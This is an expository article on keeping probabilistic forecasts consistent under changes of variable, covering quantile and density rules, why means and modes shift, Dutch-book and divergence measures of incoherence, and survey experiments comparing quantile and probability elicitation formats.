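# Consistency of probabilistic forecasts when the forecast variable is changed

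## What must stay the same when a forecast is restated on another scale?

A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to the possible values of an uncertain quantity. There is usually more than one way to state it. An investor can forecast next year's share price or the return on today's price. An epidemiologist can forecast an outbreak's growth rate or its doubling time, and a forecast of when advanced artificial intelligence will arrive can give the year or the number of years left. In each pair, either number determines the other. Statisticians call switching between them a reparametrisation, or change of variable, and probability theory determines how the forecast must change as a result. In experiments, people's forecasts often don't follow these rules. Recognising such failures requires knowing what should stay the same and what should change. Some familiar summaries, including the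 mean, are supposed to change.

Suppose that, at the start of 2027, a forecaster is unsure when some event will occur. If T is the wait in years, the forecaster could report the calendar date 2027 + T, the wait T, its natural logarithm ln T, or the yearly rate R = 1/T (a wait of ten years corresponds to a rate of 0.1 a year). Suppose also that the forecaster's belief about T is lognormal, which means that ln T is normally distributed, with a median wait of ten years and a standard deviation of 1 for ln T. There is then a 68% chance that the wait is within a factor of 2.7 of ten years, so between 3.7 and 27 years. Only the particular numbers below depend on the lognormal shape.

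The cumulative distribution function, or CDF, gives the probability that the quantity is at or below each value. In the example it is 24% at five years, 50% at ten and 76% at twenty. A quantile is the value at which the CDF reaches a given probability. The 10% quantile is 2.8 years, the 50% quantile, or median, is ten years, and the 90% quantile is 36 years. The density is the slope of the CDF. At ten years it is 0.040 per year, so the one-year window centred on ten years holds about 4% of the probability. The mean is the average of the possible values weighted by their probability. Here it is 16.5 years, well above the median, because the small chance of very long waits raises it. The mode is the value where the density peaks, here 3.7 years.

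### The rules for probabilities, quantiles and densities

Podobnik and Živko (2005), in *On Consistent and Calibrated Inference about the Parameters of Sampling Distributions*, start from the consistency requirement that two people in equivalent states of knowledge must assign the same probabilities. They imagine two scientists who time the decay of unstable particles with clocks that run at different speeds. If the second clock runs five times as fast, the first scientist's tenth interval is the second scientist's intervals 46 to 50. Both descriptions refer to the same event, so the probability must be the same. The argument requires only a one-to-one translation between the scales, so it still works if the second scientist records the logarithm of the time, even though equal intervals on one scale are then very unequal on the other.

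The rules follow in a few lines. Let X be the original quantity and Y = g(X) the new one, where g is strictly monotone (always increasing or always decreasing) and continuous, and let g⁻¹ be the translation back. If g is increasing, then Y is at or below y exactly when X is at or below g⁻¹(y). These are one event under two descriptions, so

F_Y(y) = F_X(g⁻¹(y)),

where F_X and F_Y are the two CDFs. Setting both sides equal to a probability p and solving for y gives the rule for quantiles, Q_Y(p) = g(Q_X(p)). In words, to find a quantile on the new scale, translate the old quantile. The 10% quantile of the wait is 2.8 years, so the 10% quantile of the calendar date is 2.8 years after the start of 2027, or October 2029, and the 10% quantile of ln T is ln 2.8.

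A decreasing g turns the order round. A long wait is a low rate, so the event "R is at most r" is the event "T is at least 1/r". For a continuous distribution this gives

F_Y(y) = 1 − F_X(g⁻¹(y)) and Q_Y(p) = g(Q_X(1 − p)).

The 10% quantile of the rate therefore comes from the 90% quantile of the wait, and is 1/36, or 0.028 a year. A forecaster can easily make the bookkeeping mistake of converting 2.8 years to 0.36 a year and entering it as the 10% quantile of the rate. The median of the wait converts directly to the median of the rate because 50% is its own complement. *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions* (Tyralis and Papacharalampous, 2026) sets out both quantile rules and the special case of the median.

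Textbooks tend to state the quantile rule slightly too broadly, for any monotone g. *Quantiles Equivariance* (2010) shows that the rule can fail even for a strictly increasing g if g has jumps; with the usual definition of a quantile, g has to be continuous from the left. For example, in Britain in 1752, the day after 2 September was 14 September. If a forecast put exactly half its probability before the midnight between them, the median moment, translated into a date, would fall on 14 September, while the median calculated from the dates themselves would fall at the end of 2 September. For decreasing functions, *Quantiles symmetry* (2010) gives the exact version of the swap between p and 1 − p, which again needs care only where the function jumps or where the distribution has gaps or lumps. These exceptions don't affect years, logarithms and rates, at least as long as the forecast gives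 some probability to every stretch of time, but they can matter for scales with rounding or gaps.

Densities need an extra factor. Differentiating the CDF rule gives

f_Y(y) = f_X(g⁻¹(y)) · |dg⁻¹/dy|.

The factor on the right is the number of units of the old scale that fit into one unit of the new scale at that point. For the logarithm it equals T, so the density at ten years goes from 0.040 per year to 0.40 per unit of log time. For the rate it equals 1/r², which is 100 at r = 0.1, so the density there is 4.0. This density can exceed 1 because it is probability per unit of rate, and one arrival per year is a large unit compared with a median of 0.1. Multiplying by the factor keeps the probability of every interval unchanged. Podobnik and Živko note that equal information implies equal probabilities but not equal densities.

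A reader can therefore learn little from the shape of a density curve without knowing the scale. Cousins (2018), in *Lectures on Statistics in Theory*, written for particle physicists, notes that any continuous quantity has a flat density when it is re-expressed as the value of its own CDF. Whether a density is flat or peaked depends on the choice of variable as well as the belief, which is one reason a uniform distribution is a doubtful way to express ignorance.

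### Why means and modes do not carry over

The rules above apply to events and quantiles but not to averages. In the example, the mean rate is 0.165 a year, and its reciprocal is 6.1 years, but the mean wait is 16.5 years. A forecaster could therefore report a mean wait of 16.5 years and a mean rate of 0.165 a year without being inconsistent.

The reason is Jensen's inequality, which says that for a convex function (one that curves upwards, like 1/t) the average of the function is at least the function of the average. To see it, draw the tangent to 1/t at the mean wait m. The curve never dips below its tangent, so

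1/t ≥ 1/m − (t − m)/m²

for every positive t. Now average both sides over the forecast. The last term vanishes, because deviations from the mean average to zero, and what remains is that the mean of 1/T is at least 1/m. Here 1/m is 0.061 and the mean of 1/T is 0.165, so the gap is nearly threefold. There is also a less formal way to see it. A 36-year wait adds thirteen times as much to the mean wait as an equally probable 2.8-year wait does. In the mean rate the weights are the other way round, and the short wait counts thirteen times as much as the long one.

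Siegel's paradox, debated for decades, is a version of this problem in currency markets. Suppose a euro will be worth either one dollar or two, with equal chances. The expected price of a euro is 1.50 dollars. The expected price of a dollar is 0.75 euros, which corresponds to 1.33 dollars per euro. Two traders who each use the expected value in their own currency therefore disagree about a fair price for future delivery, although they agree about every probability. In *Future exchange rates and Siegel's paradox*, Mallahi-Karai and Safari (2018) looked for a way to combine two equally likely rates into one number that avoids this conflict. They required that the order of the rates not matter, that counting in cents multiply the answer by a hundred, and that inverting the rates invert the answer. Only the geometric mean, the square root of the product, meets all these conditions, and it gives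 1.41 dollars. With three or more possible rates, it is no longer the only method that qualifies; the median does too.

The geometric mean is not quite as good a choice as the median, although both are ten years in the lognormal example. It carries over under reciprocals and changes of unit, but not under a change of starting point. Taking the geometric mean of the calendar year and subtracting 2027 gives 16.4 years, which is close to the ordinary mean because the logarithm is almost a straight line over a few decades when the values are near 2,000. The ordinary mean carries over under any linear change, such as moving from a wait to a date or from years to months, but in general under no other change.

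Tyralis and Papacharalampous give a formula for how the average of a lognormal quantity depends on the scale used. Raising the quantity to the power a, taking the mean and then undoing the power gives exp(μ + aσ²/2), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm. With the numbers used here, averaging the square of the wait gives 27 years, averaging the wait itself gives 16.5, averaging its square root gives 12.8 and averaging its reciprocal gives 6.1. As a approaches zero, the result approaches ten years, the answer from averaging logarithms. The spread between these answers grows with σ², so a forecaster who is nearly certain can ignore the choice of scale. For a forecaster who is very unsure, as those forecasting distant technology tend to be, that choice can matter more than anything else that goes into the average.

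Modes shift for a different reason. The factor in the density rule is larger where each new unit covers more of the old scale, so the peak moves towards those parts. On the scale of years, the density is 0.066 at 3.7 years and 0.040 at ten years, so the earlier date looks more likely. On the log scale, the two densities are 0.24 and 0.40, and the order reverses. Both comparisons are right because they compare different windows. A one-year window around 3.7 years holds 6.6% of the probability, against 4.0% for a one-year window around ten. If each window instead extends 10% either side of its centre, the earlier one holds about 4.8% and the later one 8.0%. The "most likely" arrival date therefore depends on how the width of the window is set.

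| Summary | From the wait T | From ln T, read back | From the rate 1/T, read back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| Central 80% interval | 2.8 to 36 years | 2.8 to 36 years | 2.8 to 36 years |
| Mean | 16.5 years | 10 years | 6.1 years |
| Mode | 3.7 years | 10 years | 27 years |

The two modes in the bottom row, 3.7 and 27 years, are the ends of the central 68% interval. The single most probable value can therefore fall at either end of the plausible range, depending on whether the question is about years or rates. Cousins points out that the most probable lifetime of a particle is not the inverse of its most probable decay rate, while the median lifetime is the inverse of the median rate. *Use of the median in Physics and Astronomy* (2008) gives a two-line proof for the median. Half the probability lies below the median, and a monotone function moves all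 of that half to one side of the translated value, which is therefore the median on the new scale.

Like modes, some intervals change when a forecast is restated on another scale. The central 80% interval does not, because its endpoints are quantiles, with 10% of the probability beyond each. The shortest 80% interval, which some analysts prefer, can change. In the example, the shortest interval in years runs from 0.6 to 23 years, while the shortest interval for the rate, converted back to years, runs from 4.3 to 173. Both contain 80% of the probability under the same forecast. As Cousins notes, the percentage alone does not determine which interval to report, so a convention is needed.

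The mode's dependence on scale matters in machine learning, where models are often fitted by choosing the most probable parameter values. *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (2023) illustrates this with a curve built as a weighted sum of bumps. Fitting the weights directly favoured small weights and a smooth curve. Fitting one over each weight instead, which describes the same model, favoured weights away from zero, used more of the bumps and produced a rougher curve with different predictions.

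### Levels and dates

Forecasters often derive an arrival date from a forecast of something else. An engineer forecasts the wear of a part to estimate when it will fail, and an AI forecaster may project the best score on a test to estimate when it will pass a threshold. The date and the level are not one-to-one functions of each other, since knowing when a score will pass 90 is not enough to work out what it will be in 2035, but the two forecasts still constrain each other tightly.

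Suppose the level never falls, as with a record or accumulated wear. Let L(t) be the level at date t, and let T be the first date on which it reaches a threshold h. If the level has reached h by date t, it is still at least h at t, because it cannot have dropped. If it is at least h at t, it must have reached h at t or earlier. So "T is at most t" and "L(t) is at least h" are the same event, and

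P(T ≤ t) = P(L(t) ≥ h).

Reliability engineers use this identity. *What Quality Engineers Need to Know about Degradation Models* (Clark, Min and colleagues, 2025) defines the failure date as the first moment when wear reaches a set threshold, so a model of the wear implies a distribution of failure dates. One of its examples follows 15 lasers that need more and more current to keep their light constant, and counts a laser as failed once its current has risen by 10%. This approach is useful because an engineer can forecast failure dates before many lasers, or any, have failed.

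The identity holds for every pair of a date and a threshold, so the probabilities can be arranged in a table with thresholds as rows and dates as columns. Each cell gives the probability that the level has reached that threshold by that date. A row gives the CDF of one arrival date, and a column gives the distribution of the level on one date, so forecasts of arrival dates and forecasts of levels fill in the same cells. Low quantiles of the arrival date correspond to high quantiles of the level, much as they did for the rate. If there is a 10% chance of reaching h within 2.8 years, then h is the 90% quantile of the level 2.8 years from now. Medians correspond to medians, so a forecaster whose median date for reaching h is ten years away must also hold that the median level ten years from now is h.

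Means do not match here either. Suppose the level starts at zero, rises at a constant but unknown speed, and reaches h after a time T, which has the lognormal distribution from the example. The level at date t is then h·t/T, and its mean is h·t times the mean of 1/T. The mean level passes h after 6.1 years, the median level passes h after ten years, and the mean arrival date is 16.5 years away. Two people with the same forecast will therefore give different dates if one finds where the mean level crosses the threshold and the other averages the arrival dates. The first person's date will be more than ten years earlier.

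If the level can fall, the identity fails, because the level may reach h and then drop back. The chance of having reached h by date t is then at least as large as the chance of being at or above h on that date, and it can be much larger. For Brownian motion, the standard model of a continuous random walk, it is exactly twice as large for any h above the starting point. The identity does hold for the running maximum, the highest level so far, because the maximum never falls. *Dynamics at the edge for independent diffusing particles* (2023) applies this to a cloud of randomly moving particles: the probability that the maximum is still below a given point equals the probability that the first particle has yet to arrive there. The paper derives the distribution of the maximum for a large cloud, then uses the identity to get the arrival time of the first particle. A forecaster of share prices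 or of a company's lead over its rivals has to distinguish the current value from the record. For the best result ever achieved on a test, the two are the same, provided the test does not change.

### Changes of scale, of question and of event

Two forecasts may disagree because of a change in the scale, in what the question asks for, or in the event. These causes are easy to confuse because each one changes both the wording of the question and the number in the answer.

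A change of scale replaces the quantity with another that corresponds to it one-to-one. The rate exceeds 0.2 a year exactly when the wait is shorter than five years, so a consistent forecaster gives both events the same probability, which is 24% for the example forecaster.

A question can be restated without changing the quantity by switching whether the value or the probability is given. In a fixed-value question, such as "How likely is arrival within five years?", the forecaster is given a value and supplies its probability. In a fixed-probability question, such as "By when is there a 24% chance of arrival?", the forecaster is given a probability and supplies the value. The answers, 24% and five years, describe the same point on the CDF, and a consistent forecaster gives the same curve for both types of question. The exception is when the forecaster takes the years or percentages in the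 question as a hint about the answer. The question has then supplied new information, and the forecaster's belief may reasonably change.

Changing the event, rather than the scale, can change the forecast because different events may have different probabilities. Clark and colleagues warn that moving the failure threshold on the same wear curves can give failure dates with wildly different distributions. A machine passing an exam in a laboratory and a machine passing it and being on sale are also different events, even if the survey questions about them look similar. Their probabilities need not be equal, but if the second event cannot happen without the first, it cannot be more probable than the first by any given date, and none of its quantiles can come earlier than the corresponding quantile of the first.

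A change of this kind is easy to miss when a forecast uses the word "rate". In the example, R is one over the wait, and its median is 0.1 a year. Many people will instead take "yearly rate" to mean the chance that the event arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. For the same forecaster, that chance is 7.6% in the eleventh year, and it changes from year to year. It follows from the whole distribution of T but is a different quantity from R, so the forecaster can consistently give 0.1 a year as the median of R and 7.6% as the chance for the eleventh year.

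## How can one test whether two answers express the same belief?

Someone who gives a median wait of ten years, and later puts the chance of arrival within ten years at 35%, has broken the quantile rule. The change of question may not have caused the conflict, because people also contradict themselves when they answer the same question twice. They think it through afresh and are not equally careful each time. A test therefore has to compare the gap between answers on different scales with the gap between repeated answers on the same scale.

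### The procedure

Suppose a person forecasts both a wait T and the rate 1/T. The experimenter elicits a probability distribution for each by asking questions that fix either a value or a probability. The experimenter then converts all the answers to one scale, so that a 10% quantile of 0.05 a year for the rate becomes a 90% quantile of twenty years for the wait. Finally, the experimenter measures the distance between the two CDFs and compares it with the distance between the person's answers when the same question is asked twice.

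Most people answer only a few questions, but their answers can often be compared without fitting a curve through them. Suppose a person's quantile answers are a 10% chance by three years and a 50% chance by ten. A CDF never falls, so their probability for five years must lie between 10% and 50%. An answer of 30% to a direct question about five years is consistent with that range, while an answer of 5% conflicts with it by at least five percentage points. A fitted curve would give a single figure for five years and probably show some gap in both cases, but part of that gap would come from the shape of the curve.

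To get the repeated answers, the experimenter can randomly assign people to four groups. One group answers in years both times, another answers in rates both times, and the other two answer once on each scale, in opposite orders. If the scale has no effect, the average distance between a person's two answers should be about the same in the mixed groups as in the groups that stayed on one scale. That average will be above zero even if the scale has no effect, because answers vary randomly and a distance can't be negative. The experimenter can also count how many people gave an earlier median in years than in rates, and how many gave a later one. If the random variation is of the same kind on both scales, the two counts should be roughly equal.

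Choosing how long to wait between the two answers involves a compromise. In an experiment in *Plinko* (2021), participants drew a whole probability distribution, did an unpleasant distraction task and then drew the distribution again. Their reliability had two peaks because some people reproduced their first drawing well and others did not, so the average difference between the two drawings would describe neither group. According to the paper, a proper retest needs hours or days between the drawings, not minutes. During a longer wait, though, news may change the belief itself.

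Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, used a design of this kind with 1,147 people over seven surveys. Each person answered two sets of forecasting questions in the first survey and again in the fifth, giving quantiles for the set they had first answered with probabilities, and vice versa. This gives a difference between formats for each person. But nobody answered the same set twice in the same format, so there is no same-format difference to compare it with.

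### Which measures of the gap depend on the scale

Suppose two answers imply lognormal distributions for the wait T, one with a median of ten years and the other with a median of fifteen, and both with a standard deviation of 1 for ln T. The distance between these distributions depends on the measure used and, for some measures, also on the scale on which the wait is expressed.

| Measure | In years | In log years | In rates (1/T) |
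|---|---|---|---|
| Largest CDF difference | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Total variation | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Difference of means | 8.2 | 0.41 | 0.055 |
| Wasserstein distance | 8.2 | 0.41 | 0.055 |

The largest CDF difference is the greatest vertical distance between the two curves. Here it is 0.16, at 12.2 years, where one CDF is 0.58 and the other is 0.42. A change of scale stretches, squeezes or reverses the horizontal axis but does not change the vertical distances, so the largest difference is the same on every scale.

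Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two forecasts give to the same set of values, including sets with gaps. It is never smaller than the largest CDF difference and can be much larger. If one forecast puts all its probability on even years and the other on odd years, total variation is at its maximum of 1, even though the two CDFs may stay close together. Total variation doesn't depend on the scale because any set of waits corresponds to a set of rates with the same probability.

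The Kullback-Leibler divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities, using the first forecast's probabilities as weights:

KL = ∫ f(x) ln[f(x)/g(x)] dx.

A change of variable multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio does not change, and neither do the weights f(x) dx, which are probabilities. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) proves that all f-divergences, including total variation and Kullback-Leibler, are invariant under such a change. For a single quantity, the largest CDF difference is also invariant, because it uses only the order of the values, which a continuous one-to-one change either keeps or reverses. This contradicts the claim in *The Optimal 'AND'* (2020) that every measure with this invariance must come from one family, which includes Kullback-Leibler but not the largest CDF difference.

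In its simplest form, the Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. It equals the area between the two CDFs, so stretching the horizontal axis changes it. In the example, it equals the difference between the means because one CDF lies entirely to the left of the other. If the CDFs cross, the means can be equal even though the distance is positive.

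The choice of scale can change which of two people looks less consistent, not just the units of the distance. Suppose a second person's answers imply medians of one year and three years, again with a standard deviation of 1 for ln T. In years, the Wasserstein distance is 3.3 for this person and 8.2 for the first, so the first looks less consistent. In log years, it is 1.10 for the second person and 0.41 for the first, so the second looks less consistent. The largest CDF difference is 0.42 for the second person and 0.16 for the first on either scale.

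Whether sensitivity to scale is a fault depends on the purpose. *Stochastic Inverse Problem* (2024) calls it alarming that f-divergences do not reflect how strongly a map magnifies errors, because the paper is about recovering an unknown input from a measured output, where a tiny error in one may mean a huge error in the other. A planner who pays for every year of delay also has good reason to use a distance in years. For testing whether two answers express the same belief, however, insensitivity to scale is an advantage. Among the invariant measures, the largest CDF difference is usually the most practical. Kullback-Leibler divergence requires complete densities, and it is infinite if the second answer rules out a period to which the first gives some probability.

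### The sure loss from two prices for one event

Bets can turn the gap between the two answers into a loss of money. Suppose a person puts the chance of a wait under ten years at 50% and the chance of a rate above 0.1 a year at 30%, though these are the same event. Suppose they also treat each probability as a fair price for a contract that pays one dollar if the event occurs. A trader sells them the contract for 50 cents and buys an identical one from them for 30 cents. If the event occurs, the person collects a dollar on one contract and pays out a dollar on the other. If it doesn't, neither contract pays, so the person loses 20 cents either way.

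The loss per contract equals the difference between the two probabilities, so a trader who can choose any date will pick the one where the CDFs are furthest apart. The largest CDF difference is therefore the largest sure loss on a single pair of such contracts. For the lognormal answers with medians of ten and fifteen years, this loss is 16 cents, on a contract for arrival within 12.2 years.

Doubling the bets doubles the loss without making the person any less consistent, so a measure of inconsistency has to divide the loss by the size of the bets. *Measures of incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2002) compares several ways to do this. Dividing the 20-cent loss by the larger of the two one-dollar stakes gives 0.2, and dividing it by their sum gives 0.1. Dividing it by the deposit needed to cover the person's worst loss on each bet separately, which is 50 cents for the purchase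 plus 70 cents for the sale, gives about 0.17. Published figures are comparable only if they use the same divisor.

The idea comes from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, whose *La prévision* (1937) identified a person's degrees of belief with the prices at which they would bet. De Finetti called a set of prices coherent if no combination of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. Suppose someone prices arrival in the first five years at 20 cents, arrival in the next five at 20 cents, and arrival within ten years at 50 cents. A trader sells them the ten-year contract and buys the other two from them. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the person loses 10 cents. To rule out such a loss, the ten-year price must equal the sum of the other two. More generally, any prices that break the axioms of probability permit a sure loss, and conversely, prices that obey the axioms do not,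 at least for a finite number of bets.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out several objections to treating such a loss as proof of irrationality. A person can refuse to bet, and a trader who took the opposite side of each bet would give them a sure gain. A trader may also need to know a complicated logical truth to exploit the prices, in which case the person may reasonably not know it either. Similarly, if someone gives conflicting answers because they haven't worked out that a rate above 0.1 a year means a wait under ten years, they have failed to convert one quantity into the other and may not hold two different beliefs about the future.

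De Finetti also gave a version that involves no opponent. It scores each probability by its squared distance from the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if not, so lower scores are better. Answers of 50% and 30% score 0.74 in total if the event occurs and 0.34 if it doesn't. Answering 40% both times scores 0.72 and 0.32, which is better in either case. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane show in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence* that this second criterion rules out the same sets of probabilities as the first, and that this also holds for a wide range of other proper scoring rules (formulas under which people expect to score best by reporting what they believe). The scoring version answers the complaint about refusing to bet, since it only requires that the person care about accuracy.

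Sure loss ignores the ratio between two answers, which a forecaster might care about. Answers of 2% and 22% lose 20 cents, and so do answers of 40% and 60%, although the first pair differs by a factor of eleven. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, measure inconsistency as the distance to the nearest coherent set of probabilities, with a choice of distances. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the 2% and 22% pair is three times as inconsistent as the other. Like sure loss, this measure doesn't depend on the scale of the forecast variable, because it uses only the probabilities of events. It suits forecasts in which small probabilities of early arrival matter most.

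### A group test that needs no curve fitting

An experimenter can test for inconsistency even if nobody answers more than one question. The experimenter randomly splits people into two groups, then asks one for the median wait and the other for the probability of arrival within t years, for some chosen t.

For a person with CDF F, the median m is the earliest time at which F reaches 50%. If m is at most t, then F(t) is at least F(m), because a CDF never falls, and so F(t) is at least 50%. Conversely, if F(t) is at least 50%, then F has reached 50% by time t, and since m is the earliest such time, m is at most t. So

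m ≤ t exactly when F(t) ≥ 50%.

A person's median is at most t exactly when they assign a probability of at least 50% to the outcome being at most t, whatever the shape of their distribution. Suppose people are randomly assigned to state either their median or that probability. If both questions elicit the same beliefs, the share of the first group with a median of at most t must match the share of the second group with a probability of at least 50%, up to sampling error.

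In a hypothetical experiment, each group has 400 people and t is ten years. In the first group, 55% give a median of ten years or less. In the second, 35% give a probability of 50% or more to arrival within ten years. The standard error of the difference is 3.4 percentage points, so the 20-point gap is nearly six standard errors. With 40 people in each group, the same gap would be less than two standard errors and could be due to chance. An experimenter needs about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point gap between percentages near 50%, at the 5% significance level.

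The second group's average probability is the wrong figure for this comparison. If half the group says 90% and half says 40%, the average is 65%, but only half the group has a median of at most t.

The same proof shows that, for any probability p, a person's p-quantile is at most t exactly when the probability they give to the event happening by t is at least p. A survey that asks one group for three quantiles and the other for probabilities at three dates therefore provides nine comparisons, and the analyst has to allow for the greater chance that one of them fails by luck. In *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, Healy uses the equivalence to elicit a single person's median. On each row of a list, the person chooses between a 50% chance of ten dollars and ten dollars if the quantity is less than x. The value of x rises with each row, and the person should switch to the second option when it passes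 their median.

### One person twice, or two groups once

The group test gives a minimum for the share of people who are inconsistent, though it can't show whether a particular person is. If 55% would give a median of at most ten years and 35% would give a probability of at least 50% that the event will happen within ten years, then at least 20% would answer the two questions inconsistently, sampling error aside. The true share may be much higher, because people whose answers imply an earlier date when they are asked for years than when they are asked for probabilities can offset people who do the reverse. Two groups can therefore match perfectly even if hardly anyone is consistent.

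Asking each person both questions avoids this cancellation and shows who is inconsistent and by how much. It also requires fewer people, because differences of opinion between participants no longer add noise to the comparison. But the first answer can affect the second. Someone who remembers saying "ten years" can work out that 50% is the matching reply without consulting their beliefs, and may feel pressure to do so to look consistent. Others may take the second question as a hint that their first answer was wrong. Memory and the wish to look consistent both hide inconsistency, so conflicting answers are stronger evidence of inconsistent beliefs than matching answers are of consistent ones.

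Researchers often try to hide the connection between the two questions with filler questions or a delay. Aczel, Szollosi and Bago tested how well this works in three experiments in *The Effect of Transparency on Framing Effects in Within-subjects Designs*. To check how obvious the purpose is, Lambdin and Shaffer (2009), in *Are within-subjects designs transparent?*, showed students both versions of several classic experiments and asked them to guess what the researcher hoped to find. With a language model, the experimenter can ask each question in a fresh session, so the model has no memory of its first answer.

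An experiment can combine both designs by asking everyone both questions in random order. Comparing the first answers between groups gives a test that memory of an earlier answer can't have affected, and comparing each person's two answers shows whether individuals are consistent. If the first answers conflict between groups but each person's two answers agree, people are probably making their second answer fit their first.

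### Other explanations for a gap

Rounding is the most common reason that answers expressing the same belief seem to conflict. A person who rounds to the nearest five years says "ten" for any median between 7.5 and 12.5. For the lognormal forecaster with a median of ten, the CDF rises from 39% to 59% over that range, so rounding alone could account for a gap of about ten percentage points. People round rates and probabilities to different numbers, so the errors needn't cancel. An experimenter can treat each answer as the range of values that would round to it, and count a conflict only if no values in the ranges agree.

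The group test is especially sensitive to answers of exactly 50%, because that is where its dividing line falls. Gouret (2015), in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, describes an inappropriate heap of 50% answers as a robust finding in surveys of probabilistic expectations. Some of these answers seem to mean "no idea", and taking them all at face value biases the totals. A simple precaution is to run the comparison twice, counting people who answered 50% as above the line the first time and below it the second. If 10% of the second group in the earlier example had said exactly 50%, its share would lie between 25% and 35%, still far below the first group's 55%. Answers also heap at round dates, so it helps to choose t away from them.

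Some answers show that the person misunderstood the question. Zhu and colleagues asked for five quantiles in rising order, and some people gave values that fell as the probability rose, or that rose and then fell like a bell curve. No belief corresponds to such answers. Deleting them can bias a comparison between randomly assigned groups, because it removes confused people from the group asked for quantiles but leaves equally confused people in the other. A comprehension check before random assignment, with the same exclusion rule for everyone, avoids this problem.

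The wording of a question may also elicit the wrong summary. Someone asked when they "expect" the event may reasonably report the mean, which is 16.5 years for the lognormal forecaster. The same person gives a 57% chance of arrival within twelve years, so a test at twelve years that took the mean for the median would find a conflict, even though both answers follow from one distribution. Asking for a "best guess" carries a similar risk. Healy notes that paying people only when their guess is correct elicits the mode, which is 3.7 years for this forecaster when the forecast is of waits. The question should ask for the time by which arrival is as likely as not.

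Finally, the two questions may describe different events, which is a serious concern in surveys of AI researchers. If the experimenter can still change the questions, asking each wording in both formats separates the effect of wording from the effect of format. If the answers are already in, a one-sided test may still be possible. Suppose again that a machine must pass an exam before it goes on sale. People in one group give their median sale date, and people in the other give their probability that the machine passes by year t. A consistent person whose median sale date is t or earlier must give at least a 50% probability of a pass by t. The share of the second group giving at least 50% should therefore be no smaller than the share of the first group with a median of t or earlier. If it is smaller by more than sampling error, the answers are inconsistent. If it is larger, the difference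 could reflect the time between passing the exam and going on sale.

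## Do people give the same distribution when asked for values instead of probabilities?

Zhu and colleagues asked people for the dollar's closing price in Russian roubles on 31 May 2024, with a version of the question in each format. In the fixed-probability version, the respondent sees five percentages (5, 25, 50, 75 and 95) and enters an exchange rate for each, such that the closing price has that percentage chance of being at or below the rate. In the fixed-value version, the respondent sees five ranges: below 80 roubles, 80 to 85, 85 to 90, 90 to 95, and 95 or more. The respondent gives each range a percentage, and the percentages must total 100.

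Suppose someone assigns probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% to five ranges divided at 80, 85, 90 and 95 roubles. Their CDF is then 10% at 80, 30% at 85, 70% at 90 and 90% at 95. If the same person also gives quantiles, the two sets of answers are consistent only if the 5% quantile is below 80, the 25% quantile is between 80 and 85, the median is between 85 and 90, the 75% quantile is between 90 and 95, and the 95% quantile is above 95.

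The two tasks differ in difficulty, though, and in the information they give the respondent. The ranges suggest which exchange rates the survey's designers thought plausible, and the choice of ranges can change the answers. The empty boxes in the fixed-probability version give no such hint. Respondents can also fill them with out-of-order values, which match no distribution, whereas any five percentages that total 100 form one. A confused respondent may therefore make visible errors only in the fixed-probability version.

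### Why two comparisons favour different formats

*A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas, Budescu and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment with methods from decision analysis, where an analyst typically elicits a person's distribution through a series of choices. The fixed-probability method used a probability wheel, a disc with a coloured sector whose share of the disc represents the probability. In the usual procedure, the person chooses between a bet that the wheel will stop in the sector and a bet that the quantity is below some value. The analyst changes the value until the person has no preference, and that value is the quantile. In the fixed-value method, the value stays the same and the person's choices reveal the probability that the quantity is below it.

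The fixed-value method did slightly but consistently better on monotonicity (whether the answers rise in the right order) and on the accuracy and precision of the estimated quantiles. It was also slightly faster, and most participants preferred it.

Zhu and colleagues recommended nearly the opposite, at least for identifying good forecasters. The correlation between people's accuracy in the first of seven surveys and their accuracy in the fifth was 0.26 for probability answers and 0.58 for quantile answers. Each person's question sets swapped formats between the two surveys, so each correlation measures whether someone who forecasts one set of questions well also forecasts another set well. Accuracy in the three surveys in between explained 17% of the variation in first- and fifth-survey accuracy for probabilities and 66% for quantiles.

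The same difference appeared within single sets of six questions. Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1, measures how far people who do well on some questions in a set also do well on the rest. It ranged from 0.06 to 0.56 for probability answers, with an average of about 0.36, and from 0.54 to 0.76 for quantile answers, with an average of about 0.67. By the standard formula relating reliability to test length, about 21 probability questions would be as reliable as six quantile questions.

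These results don't contradict those of Abbas and colleagues, because respondents can be ranked reliably even when their answers are inaccurate. If everyone in a group gave intervals that were far too narrow, the group's ranking could still be stable. Persistent mistakes can even make a ranking more stable, because a respondent who misreads the quantile question in every survey will score badly each time, which raises the correlation. Zhu and colleagues saw more errors and signs of confusion in the quantile format, which agrees with the earlier finding on monotonicity, although their ranges left less room for visible errors.

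Zhu and colleagues also scored the two kinds of answer differently. They scored the quantile answers with the S-score, which depends on how far each stated value is from the outcome. They scored the probability answers with an ordinal Brier score, which depends on how much probability the person put on the wrong side of each boundary between ranges. Suppose the dollar had closed at 120 roubles, and two people had both put 90% on "95 or more", but one had a median of 97 and the other 118. If their other percentages also matched, their ordinal Brier scores would be identical, but their S-scores would be far apart.

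In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, when a question resolved close to the expected value, the probability scores of good and bad forecasters fell within a narrow band. When it resolved far from that value, the only perfect scores went to poor forecasters who had made extreme forecasts and got lucky. Both effects make the scores less reliable by making it harder to tell skill from luck. Some of the reliability gap therefore comes from the scores, and the experiment can't show how much comes from the way people answer. A reanalysis could convert each set of quantile answers into probabilities for the five ranges and score both formats with the ordinal Brier rule. If the gap persisted, the scoring rule could not fully explain it.

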